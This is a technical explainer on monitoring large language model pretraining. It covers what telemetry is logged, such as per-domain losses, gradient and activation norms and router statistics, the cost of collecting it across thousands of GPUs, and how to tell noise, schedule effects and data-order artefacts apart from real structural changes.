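# Monitoring Language Model Pretraining with Per-Domain Losses and Activation Statistics

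## What is logged during a pretraining run, and what counts as a structural change?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of making one. The network processes trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. After each portion, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that text slightly more probable. The K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made 1.25 million such adjustments to a model with 70 billion parameters (*K2-V2*, 2025).

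Nobody can inspect 70 billion numbers individually, so engineers log summaries during the run. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025), the usual summaries are norms of the weights, gradients and activations. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures their overall size. These measurements are the run's telemetry, and a single measurement tracked across steps, such as the norm of the activations in layer 12, is a stream. Streams move constantly, and engineers want to know whether a given movement accompanies a structural change, meaning a lasting change in what the model computes or in whether some part of it still works.

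### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69.

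If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a 16-byte text, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Dividing the average loss by ln 2 gives 2 bits per token, and multiplying by the 4/16 tokens per byte gives 0.5 bits per byte.

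If a second tokenizer splits the same 16 bytes into eight tokens and the model's total loss on the text is still 8 bits, the loss per token halves and perplexity falls to 2, even though the model predicts the text no better. Bits per byte stays at 0.5. *Byte Language Models* (2026) therefore uses bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers on the validation set from the training of OLMo 3, an open model. The set contains 18,523 documents from sources that include books, Reddit, code and Wikipedia.

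The correction is incomplete. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, looked at untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Each has a loss of ln V, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel: on English web text the untrained models score best in bits per byte with a vocabulary near 24,000, having learned nothing. Inside a single run this hardly matters. The tokenizer stays the same, so on a fixed text bits per byte is the loss times a constant and the two curves have the same shape. The problem comes up when someone compares runs. (The ln V figure is also a handy check on a new run, whose first logged loss should sit close to it.)

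Most logs include both training loss and validation loss. Training loss is the model's loss on the text it is about to learn from, which is different at every step. Validation loss is its loss on a fixed set of text kept out of training. Averaging the loss over one source at a time, such as code or Wikipedia, gives a domain loss.

### What happens in one training step

Each step uses a batch of text, which for K2 was 1,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 9.8 million tokens. The model predicts every token in the batch, and the job averages the losses. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient norm measures the gradient's overall size as a single number. If the norm exceeds a preset threshold, most jobs scale the gradient down until its norm equals the threshold, a precaution called clipping.

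The optimizer turns the gradient into an update. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·g(t) − γλ·x(t)

where x stands for the weights, g for the gradient, γ for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. AdamW, a common choice for language models, replaces g with a running average of recent gradients and divides it, parameter by parameter, by the root of a running average of their squares. The update norm is the length of the step that results. It can part company with the gradient norm. If every gradient doubled and stayed doubled, AdamW's division would soon cancel the doubling and the update would return to about its old size.

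Dashboard labels can hide the difference between the raw gradient and the update after Adam's rescaling. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists an update-to-weight ratio among its standard diagnostics, computed as the learning rate times the raw gradient norm, divided by the weight norm. The engineers of Marin, a 32-billion-parameter model developed in the open, logged the norm of the update after Adam's rescaling. Both are reasonable to monitor, but they measure different quantities.

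The normal value of the gradient norm differs from run to run. Marin's stayed around 0.2. In the 1- and 4-billion-parameter baseline runs of *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it averaged close to 1 and exceeded the clipping threshold of 1 on more than a third of all steps. An alarm set at 0.5 would have been useful for Marin but would have gone off almost constantly in the baseline runs.

The learning rate follows a schedule, usually climbing during a short warm-up and falling later. K2's learning rate peaked at 0.00015 and decayed along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that. The team held it there because the norm of the parameters stopped changing at still lower rates. Other schedules keep the rate constant for most of the run and cut it only near the end.

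### One token's path through the model

Nearly all of the models discussed here are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a stack of layers that communicate through one shared channel, which helps explain where each signal comes from.

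The model first converts the token into a vector called its embedding, which has 8,192 numbers in K2. This vector starts the residual stream (unrelated to the logged streams). Each layer takes a copy of the current vector, usually rescaled to a standard size by a normalization step, computes something from it and adds the result back. K2 has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Activation norms are the lengths of the vectors along this path, and outlier features are single dimensions whose values are far larger in magnitude than the rest.

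Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. The scaled dot product of one position's query with another's key is an attention logit. A softmax exponentiates a position's logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Engineers can log the largest attention logit, or the entropy of the weights, which is low when nearly all the weight is on a few positions.

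The feed-forward part works on each position separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small weight matrix to get one score per expert, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts and k = 6, which used only 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. Its router entropy, the entropy of these probabilities, could range from 0, when one expert has all the probability, to ln 128, or 4.85, when the probability is spread evenly. Training runs also commonly log the load, which is the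 share of tokens that each expert receives.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual vector into output logits, one score per vocabulary entry. A job can also log their size. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which are used to compute the loss. The backward pass then computes gradients from the loss back to the embedding, so a job can record gradient norms for each layer as well as for the whole model.

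### Live logs and saved checkpoints

A training job also saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the parameters at a given step. Researchers can load these months later and compute any statistics they want. Many findings about activation norms, entropies and similar measures come from saved checkpoints rather than live telemetry, even when the conclusion is about what an engineer should monitor during a run.

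Researchers often study the Pythia models, an open suite trained by the research group EleutherAI. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) plots the distributions of weights, activations and gradients at the evenly spaced checkpoints.

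Researchers can run every checkpoint on the same text, which removes the noise caused by differences between live batches. But checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a loss spike (a sharp jump in training loss that usually lasts a few steps) can begin and end between two of them without showing up in either. A smooth curve drawn afterwards from fixed text also doesn't show that anyone could have detected the same movement in the noisy live data during training.

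### Why a stream moves

A structural change can mean that the model has learned something. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes with new random seeds, for a total of ten seeds per size including the original runs. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Around step 1,000, the models' answers to test questions stopped being random and accuracy began to climb. Earlier work had found that induction heads appear at about this point. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

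Part of a model can fail while the loss is still falling. Huang and colleagues deliberately damaged a run by lowering the numerical precision of the backward pass through attention. By step 15,000, the updates to the attention weights were concentrating in a few directions. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions share an update's energy, was 51% of its value in a healthy twin run. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and the loss began to rise only near step 19,000. However, the comparison required a healthy twin, which a real full-scale run doesn't have.

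Other movements in the logs are artefacts of the data order, the preprocessing, the schedule or the measurement, and occur while the model develops as before. Hugging Face, which developed the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, got a noisier loss curve after switching to a new data loader. *The Smol Training Playbook* explains that the loader read long documents in sequence, so one bad code file could fill a whole batch. Schedules also affect the logged values. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the gradient norm stayed flatter under a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for the first 80% of training than under the alternatives.

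The remaining variation is noise. Each batch is a random sample of text, and some samples are harder than others, so the loss and gradient norm fluctuate from batch to batch.

Choosing among these explanations from the curve alone is often hard. Conjecture saw some attention weights start moving away from their initial values quite suddenly at about the twentieth checkpoint, and could not tell whether a change in the learning-rate schedule or the learning itself was responsible.

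### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test for a structural change is whether it persists. The K2 team's alarm checked the last w steps of the loss and went off only if the lowest value was above one threshold and the highest was above a second, larger one. The first condition filters out single bad steps, and the second filters out a loss that is stuck only a little high. This test handles noise but does little against artefacts, which can be permanent. For example, the training loss in Marin's run shifted to a new level near step 190,000 and never returned.

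Marin's validation losses, measured on held-out data, did not change, so the engineers concluded that the change was in the training text, not the model. Their shuffling method stepped through the data at a fixed stride, which could leave long stretches of similar text together. But good results on held-out data do not prove that every part works. In Huang and colleagues' damaged run, accuracy on a benchmark kept improving after the updates had gone wrong. SmolLM3 had a fault from the first step, but its loss curve looked fine. Hugging Face noticed the problem only after about a trillion tokens, when checkpoint evaluations showed the model doing worse than an older model about half its size had at the same stage of training.

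A third test is whether the movement recurs in runs with other seeds or sizes. Broad stages of learning do recur. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. In all of them, predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and later those of longer and longer word sequences. Changing the order of the data seems to alter the timing of the stages more than the stages themselves. The small models in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) went through the same phases under four orderings but spent different amounts of time in each. Finer detail recurs less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel,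 2025) compared models that differed only in seed and found that their predictions converge early, then diverge sharply, and that those of the smaller models never converge again.

Checking whether an event recurs across seeds can mislead in both directions. An artefact of the schedule will appear under every seed if all the runs share that schedule, but a fault may appear under only some seeds. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) includes four mixture-of-experts runs, trained on deliberately noisy data, that differ only in the seed. Two diverged and two stayed stable, so someone with only one of the stable runs would have judged the recipe safe.

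The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that removes the effect or brings it back. Defazio did this for a rise in gradient norm that often appears late in long runs. For a layer followed by normalization, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so the update rule for gradient descent gives

‖x(t+1)‖² = (1 − λγ)²·‖x(t)‖² + γ²·‖g(t)‖²

Setting the two weight norms equal and dropping a tiny term leaves ‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ). The learning rate γ is in the denominator, so cutting it to a hundredth makes the ratio the layer drifts towards ten times larger. Defazio then scaled the weight decay λ down along with the learning rate, which keeps the ratio constant. In a 120-million-parameter model, most of the rise in gradient norm disappeared, so the learning-rate schedule had been causing most of it. The rise does not happen in every run. K2's learning rate also fell to a hundredth of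 its peak, but its gradient norm was highest halfway through the run and then declined, which the team could not explain.

An intervention is most informative when it changes only one thing. To find SmolLM3's fault, Hugging Face trained a smaller model twice, with and without splitting each layer across two processors, and the split version did worse. Both halves had started from the same random seed, and giving them separate seeds closed the gap. Marin's repairs each changed more than one thing. Its loss spikes had continued despite tighter clipping, skipped updates and a new optimizer. They stopped after the engineers added QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before multiplying them, but the same restart also included a fresh warm-up of the learning rate. The fix for the shift near step 190,000 combined a better shuffle with a cleaner set of mathematics texts, so the evidence against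 the old shuffle comes partly from the validation curves that had stayed flat.

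## What does it cost to log these signals on thousands of processors?

Stable rank, which revealed the damage in Huang and colleagues' run, requires computing a matrix's largest singular value at every measurement, while logging the loss and gradient norm adds almost no overhead. This difference matters in a large run because overhead limits which signals can be recorded, and engineers can examine only those.

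### Free by-products and expensive decompositions

The training step already computes some of these signals. The backward pass starts from the loss, clipping requires the gradient norm, and a mixture-of-experts layer sorts tokens by expert before processing them, which gives each expert's load. Logging these signals only requires keeping numbers that the job would otherwise discard. Statistics of individual weight gradients add slightly more overhead. MindStudio's *Lightweight Training Status Monitoring Tool*, the manual for a monitor in Huawei's developer toolkit, reports that tracking every weight gradient in a 20-billion-parameter model adds less than 1% to both time and memory.

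Means, maxima and norms of activations need only simple arithmetic on arrays already in memory, but the arrays are huge. K2's gradient has 70 billion entries, one per parameter. Each step processes 9.8 million tokens, and each token has a residual vector of 8,192 entries after each of 80 layers, for a total of about 6.4 trillion entries. MindStudio warns of a large slowdown from activation monitoring and suggests turning it on when something goes wrong, such as a loss spike, but this leaves the onset unrecorded. NVIDIA's *Debug features*, which documents similar tools, also warns of significant overhead and recommends logging less often than every step.

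Attention entropy and the largest attention logit are harder to get, because fused attention kernels (the programs that compute attention on the processor) never write the full table of logits to memory. An engineer needs either a kernel that returns something extra or a second pass over the queries and keys. FlexAttention, a fused kernel from PyTorch, can return the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator Z. Entropy takes one more quantity. For logits sᵢ and attention weights pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z,

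H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = ln Z − Σ pᵢsᵢ

and the kernel's optional outputs include ln Z but not the weighted average of the logits.

Spectral quantities describe how variance or energy spreads over directions, and computing them exactly requires a matrix decomposition. Jha and Reagen (2026) did this in *NerVE* while training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. For each feed-forward layer, they computed a 3,072-by-3,072 covariance matrix of the activations and then its eigenvalues, which are the variances along separate directions. One round of measurements took 14.41 seconds on a consumer graphics card, which added 1.3% to training time when done every 1,000 steps and 6.4% when done every 200. These percentages imply a training step of about 1.1 seconds, so measuring at every step would have made training take about fourteen times as long. The computation for the decomposition also grows with the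 cube of the layer's width, so doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

A job that needs only the largest singular value can use power iteration instead of a full decomposition. It multiplies a vector by the matrix, multiplies the result by the matrix's transpose, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) uses this method and reports that the number of operations is proportional to mn for one iteration on an m-by-n matrix, and to mn times the smaller of m and n for the full decomposition. For a square matrix of width 8,192, the full decomposition therefore takes 8,192 times as many operations as one iteration, ignoring constant factors. *PC Layer* (2026) also carries the vectors over from one training step to the next. The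 weights barely change between steps, so a few iterations are enough.

This makes stable rank practical to compute, since it is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) divided by the square of the largest singular value. MindStudio leaves out the squares, so its "stable rank" is the square root of the usual one. Effective rank, the number of directions with appreciable variance, depends on the whole spectrum, so it can't be computed the same way. When Jha and Reagen estimated a version of it from the top 512 eigenvalues, the error after the activation function was 54% with one approximation method and 95% with another.

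### Turning thousands of local values into one

A large training job runs on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and usually divides the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives different parts of the batch to different copies of the model. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. As a result, no single GPU has all the values needed to compute a global statistic.

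To log the gradient norm of one layer, each GPU squares the gradient entries it holds and adds them up. An all-reduce then adds these sums across the GPUs that share the layer and gives each GPU the total. The job takes the square root, copies the result to the host computer and writes it to the log. If two GPUs hold pieces with norms 3 and 4, the layer's norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, not the average of 3.5. To log a maximum, the all-reduce takes the largest value instead of adding. For a mean, the GPUs add up both their sums and their token counts, because they may have processed different numbers of tokens.

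According to NVIDIA's *Distributed training*, the company's tools automatically combine weight statistics across tensor-parallel GPUs, but the engineer must specify which GPUs to group for activation and gradient statistics under data parallelism. Otherwise, each GPU logs its own share under the same label.

Metric values can be combined correctly across GPUs after being combined poorly within each GPU. *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, from the OLMo-core library that trains the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, includes a non-default option that averages repeated records of a metric within one step. It averages each new value with the result so far, so the values 1, 1 and 4 give 2.5 instead of 2, and the logged result can depend on the order in which values arrive.

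Reducing each metric separately is slow because a tiny message takes nearly as long as a much larger one. Either way, the GPUs have to start the operation, pass messages across the network and wait for the slowest GPU. If this fixed delay is α, each metric occupies s bytes and the network moves β bytes per second, then M separate reductions take about M(α + s/β), while a single combined reduction takes about α + Ms/β.

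Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection, has 52 layers and 256 experts. Logging one load figure per expert per layer could produce up to 13,312 numbers. If each reduction across processors has a delay of 1 millisecond, reducing the numbers one at a time would take more than 13 seconds. Nearly all of that time is repeated delay, because the numbers total 53 kilobytes, which a link carrying 10 gigabytes per second moves in about 5 microseconds.

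### How Beam and Step 3.5 Flash cut the wait

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs and tracked activation statistics, router entropy, expert loads and per-layer norms of gradients and parameters. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), collecting these metrics with one reduction per metric took around 15 seconds per step. Collecting them only every 100 steps would lower the average to 150 milliseconds per step but lose most of the step-to-step detail. The on-call engineers also needed alerts in under a minute, which a 100-step interval can guarantee only if each step takes less than 0.6 seconds.

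Each measurement in the replacement system must have a declared shape, reduction type and set of GPUs that share it. The job gathers values across layers and microbatches (the small portions in which a GPU processes its share of a batch), packs them into flat buffers and performs one all-reduce for each set of GPUs. This cut the logging time to about 1 second per measured step. Reflection could then log every 10 steps, which added an average of about 100 milliseconds per step. The job writes the reduced values to durable storage, and the software computes the displayed statistics only when someone opens them.

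The Chinese company StepFun moved the reduction out of the training loop. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining a 196-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 GPUs, which together produced nearly 6 million metric messages per iteration, or almost 1,500 per GPU. StepFun estimated that a synchronous reduction would add several seconds to each iteration, roughly doubling its length. Instead, each GPU's process sends its local values to a separate metrics server and continues training. The server receives the messages in one set of processes and combines them in another, starting the reduction for an iteration only after every participant has signaled that the iteration is over. The remaining overhead is about 100 milliseconds per iteration. The records were detailed enough to reveal failures in individual experts that the training loss did not show.

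The two systems had about the same average overhead, but StepFun got values from every iteration and Reflection from every tenth. This tenfold difference doesn't measure how much better a metrics server is, because the two jobs recorded different metrics on different hardware and the server needs its own machines. The several seconds that StepFun avoided are also an estimate, whereas Reflection actually ran the slow version.

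Smaller tools use similar methods. OLMo-core records values at every step but by default stores five steps' worth before moving them to the host together and reducing them in a background thread while training continues. It checks for an infinite or undefined loss only after the reduction, so the model can train for several more steps before the run stops. The d9d training library, described in *Async Metric Collection*, schedules the reduction on a second queue of GPU work. *Agora* (2026), on training across machines connected by the internet, uses a separate monitoring system because the volume of metrics would overwhelm the channel that coordinates the machines.

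### What summaries and samples lose

A job can also save storage and communication by recording summaries. To track a mean and variance without storing the values, it needs a count n, a mean m and a sum of squared deviations S, all starting at zero. For each new value x, it increases n by one and then updates

d = x − m,  m ← m + d/n,  S ← S + d(x − m)

where the last expression uses the new m. The variance is S/n. Two GPUs can merge their summaries exactly by taking the mean weighted by their counts and adding their values of S, plus (m₁ − m₂)²·n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

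These three numbers don't record the order of the values or the shape of their distribution. A set of 50 activations equal to 1 and 50 equal to −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. So does a set of 98 zeros, one 7.07 and one −7.07, but only this second set has outliers. Also logging the maximum distinguishes the two sets, but it doesn't show how many values were close to the maximum.

A histogram keeps more of the distribution's shape by counting the values in each of, say, 64 fixed ranges, and GPUs can merge their histograms by adding the counts. But a histogram loses the exact values and their positions, so forty large activations in one dimension, which would suggest an outlier feature, look the same as forty scattered over different dimensions. The engineer also has to choose the ranges in advance, and if activations grow beyond the last boundary, they all fall in the top range.

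Averaging across GPUs can hide a local fault. If one of 6,144 GPUs has a loss of 12 while the rest have a loss of 2, the mean rises only to 2.0016. The maximum across GPUs would show the 12. NVIDIA also describes a setting that keeps the local statistics separate for later analysis.

Sampling layers or tokens also saves computation, but a job that logs every fourth layer will miss a fault confined to the layers it skips. Jha and Reagen computed their covariance matrices from 10% of the tokens, and the entropy of the spectrum after the activation function was within 2% of the value from all tokens. Yet the sampled entropy's correlation with validation loss was only −0.38, while measures taken after the activation function with every token had correlations above 0.84 in absolute value. They attribute the weaker correlation to poor sampling of directions with little variance. Sample size can't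 be the whole explanation, because the error in their effective-rank measure was 10% with a tenth of the tokens and 34% with a quarter of them. Using 10% of the tokens also cut the measurement time only from 14.41 seconds to 9.92.

### How a logging interval hides a four-step event

Suppose the activation norm of layer 12 is normally 20, jumps to 500 from step 1,043 through step 1,046, then returns to 20. A job that measures the norm every 10 steps records 20 at steps 1,040 and 1,050, so the plot shows a flat line between them. If the timing is random, measuring every 10 steps has a 40% chance of detecting a four-step spike, and measuring every 100 steps has a 4% chance. Detection is certain only if the job measures at least once every four steps.

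Averaging the norm over the logging interval reflects the event but obscures its size and duration. The average is 212 over 10 steps and 39.2 over 100 steps, and a steady norm of 39.2 would produce the same 100-step average. Recording the maximum preserves the peak of 500, but not when it occurred or how long the event lasted.

Both summaries reduce communication and storage but not computation, because the job must still compute the norm at every step. It can instead keep all 100 values in 400 bytes and send them together, as OLMo-core does with its batches of five steps. A measurement that takes 14 seconds is too slow to run at every step. Spectral measurements taken every 1,000 steps, as Jha and Reagen recommend, would catch about one in 250 four-step events.

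## How much do these curves move when the model has not changed?

Logging every step catches an event that lasts only four steps, but it also records batch-to-batch jitter. The size of that jitter determines the smallest movement worth explaining.

### The sampling error of a domain loss

Suppose a batch holds 4 million tokens and 1% of them come from one domain, such as Wikipedia. The domain loss is then an average over 40,000 tokens. Losses on single tokens vary widely, because the end of a long word is often obvious and the start of a sentence rarely is. Assume a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, a nat being the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the domain loss (its typical distance from the average over unlimited text of the same kind) would be

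2.5/√40,000 = 0.0125

The losses of tokens from one document aren't independent, since a page of dense formulas is harder to predict throughout than a page of boilerplate. If every document has m tokens, and the losses of any two tokens in a document have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the losses were independent. For documents of 1,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.009 makes this factor about 10. The standard error then grows by a factor of √10 to about 0.04, as if the batch held only 4,000 independent tokens from the domain.

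The difference between two steps contains both steps' errors, so its standard error is √2 × 0.04, or about 0.056. A drop of 0.05 from one step to the next could therefore easily be noise. Averaging over 100 steps divides the standard error of a single step by ten, to 0.004, as long as the batches are independent.

Late in a run, the loss falls too slowly to distinguish from this noise over short intervals. The largest model in the K2 team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters. In the second phase of its pretraining, the loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at the end, 190,000 steps later. If the small domain's loss fell at the same pace, two of its 100-step averages would have to be about 70,000 steps apart for the fall to reach twice the standard error of their difference.

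The tenfold inflation is an assumption, and the same run suggests that it can be far too low for the loss on a whole batch. The K2 team measures ordinary fluctuation with a rolling median over 1% of the run and the median absolute deviation from it, which a few spikes barely affect. One harmless single-step jump, from 0.89 to 1.07, was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which was therefore about 0.012. For a batch of 33.6 million independent tokens, the formula gives 0.0004. Differences between sequences could account for the gap. The batch held 4,096 sequences, and if their average losses had a standard deviation of 0.77 nats, which is plausible for a mixture of code, mathematics and web pages, the batch average would fluctuate by 0.77/√4,096 = 0.012.

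Splitting the loss by domain removes the variation caused by mixing easy and hard domains, but leaves fewer documents to average over. If a domain's 40,000 tokens came from five long documents whose average losses had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.13. An engineer should therefore estimate the noise from the run's own log and treat the independent-token formula as a lower bound. A fixed validation set avoids most of this noise.

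### Learning-rate decay and weight averaging

Fixed text doesn't cancel the effects of the schedule. At a high learning rate, the noise in each batch keeps knocking the weights around a better position nearby, and this raises the loss. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, work this out for a single weight x. AdamW's update rule is equivalent to a running average of past updates u:

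x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·u(t), with α = γλ

where γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, ½hx², and the updates are pure noise with variance σ². The variance of x then settles near ασ²/2, and the average loss near hασ²/4. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts this remaining loss to a tenth, once the running average has caught up. In a real model the jitter affects predictions on all kinds of text, so decay tends to lower every domain loss at once. The predictions do get better, but the drop is no sign that the model has just acquired a new skill.

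Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter run shows this repeatedly. During its first 200,000 steps, the engineers lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000. They then switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000, and the longer decays produced noticeable drops in both the training loss and the validation loss on English web text. (The loss on a few validation domains rose instead, because of a preprocessing artefact.) Anyone reading the curves without knowing the schedule would have seen what looked like a breakthrough every 20,000 steps. Much of such a drop can disappear when the learning rate rises again. After a long cooldown later in the run, the engineers raised the learning rate tenfold over 2,000 steps. The loss jumped, then settled only slightly below its level before the cooldown. They changed the training data at the same time, so the comparison isn't exact.

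Averaging the weights removes jitter without changing the learning rate. In the next phase of the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin's engineers kept a second copy of the model, with weights averaged over roughly the last 200 steps. On English web text, this copy's loss was steadily about 0.015 bits per byte lower than that of the model in training. The gap was 0.017 in a later phase with different data, showed no trend over time and shrank when the learning rate fell. At four bytes per token, 0.015 bits per byte is 0.04 nats per token, as large as the one-step standard error in the example above. The engineers at first applied the average in the wrong direction, so their early evaluations barely differed from those of the unaveraged model. Fixing such a bug lowers the validation curve by the whole gap without changing the model in training.

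*K2-Horizon* used checkpoint averaging instead of learning-rate decay for five of its six models. These models finished pretraining at their peak learning rate, and the team then averaged the last few checkpoints of each. For the largest model, it averaged four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart. The raw loss curves of these runs lack the late drop that decay would have produced, so their final values look worse than those of an equally good run with decay.

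### Data order and packing

The configuration records the schedule, but the order of the data can move a curve even when nobody has changed a setting.

A deliberate change of data can move the loss substantially. The largest K2-Horizon model's loss rose from an average of 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of its first phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of its second, which used more web text. The data were not the only cause, because the team had also discarded the optimizer's running averages and restarted the learning-rate warm-up. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the data mixture stayed the same near step 190,000, although the shift there looked like a change of mixture.

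Marin's data loader numbered the blocks of training text from 0 to N − 1 and read, at position i, the block

p(i) = (a·i + b) mod N

where a has no common factor with N. This visits every block exactly once, and the loader can calculate any position without storing a list. But it mixes badly for some values of a. With N = 1,000,000, a = 7 and b = 0, the loader reads blocks 0, 7, 14 and so on, and goes through the whole file from start to finish in the first seventh of the run. If the file groups similar documents together, the training text drifts from one group to the next, and the loss drifts with it.

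The engineers replaced the old shuffle with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary form of i into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds, each with its own key. Every block still appears exactly once, but neighbouring blocks end up far apart. The engineers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with the same learning-rate schedule, and the shift did not return. All the validation losses also improved. Cleaner mathematics data may explain some of that improvement, but correlated batches can also slow learning, because many consecutive updates favour the same kind of text. The old shuffle may therefore have harmed training somewhat, even though the validation curve stayed flat at step 190,000.

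Very long documents can move the curves even when the documents are well shuffled. Reflection describes a common packing method that joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences, which were 16,384 tokens long for Beam. One long document can then dominate several adjacent batches, which at scale causes periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient norm. Beam's batches held about 50 million tokens in 3,072 sequences, so a million-token document would take up 61 sequences, or only 2% of a batch. If its loss were 1 nat below the average of the rest, the batch loss would still dip by 0.02, more than the usual fluctuation in the K2 run. The gradient norm can also rise, because similar sequences produce similar gradients, which cancel less than unrelated ones do.

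Reflection's remedy is to cut long documents at random points, which change each time the data repeat, and scatter the pieces over the whole run. In matched runs of smaller models, this smoothed the gradient norm, reduced the variance of the loss and slightly improved efficiency. The matched runs used the same selection of documents, so they give cleaner evidence about ordering than Marin's repair does.

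Training two models on identical batches can also help show whether a rise in a curve comes from the data or from one model. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion-parameter and 36-billion-parameter models saw the same text at every step, as did the 7-billion and 32-billion ones. An unusually hard batch should raise both curves of a pair at the same step, while a fault in one model should raise only that model's curve.

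### Variation between seeds

Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds also differ in more than noise. Van der Wal and colleagues examined weight statistics, such as norms and variances, in their ten seeds per model size. They used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states and recorded when each run moved between them. In the 160-million-parameter models, the second transition came at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter models, it came at about step 35,000, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps even without the two most unusual seeds. A 20,000-step delay in a single run of that size is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond seed variation.

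Of the 50 runs, only those two seeds had loss spikes, and only they had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weight statistics left the usual path long before their accuracy suffered. But this was clear only in hindsight, because predicting final accuracy from the sequence of states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Models trained with different seeds can also reach similar accuracy while giving different answers to individual test questions. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5.

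Differences between seeds limit what a comparison of two recipes can establish. Reflection judged each proposed change by compute efficiency, meaning the compute the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, divided by the compute the new recipe used. The company treats a change as real only if this ratio moves by more than 5%, because seeds and sampling alone can cause smaller movements. This threshold corresponds to a difference of only 0.5% in the loss above its lower limit, if that part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.1.

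### A shared curve as a reference

These effects make it hard to know what a curve should look like. A smaller run with the same schedule and data can show the expected shape, if both runs can be put on the same scale.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found one. They subtract an estimate of the irreducible loss L₀, the level that no amount of training would get below, and divide by the final value:

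ℓ(s) = (L(s) − L₀)/(L(1) − L₀)

where s is the fraction of training completed. A common approximation explains why the model's size drops out. Suppose that a model with N parameters has loss L₀ + D^(−μ) + N^(−ν) after D tokens, in suitable units. For a given amount of compute, which is proportional to N times D, the loss is lowest when μD^(−μ) = νN^(−ν). Substituting this into ℓ gives

ℓ(s) = (r·s^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = ν/μ

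and N has disappeared. This derivation covers a constant learning rate. A decaying one bends the curve, but by about the same amount at every size.

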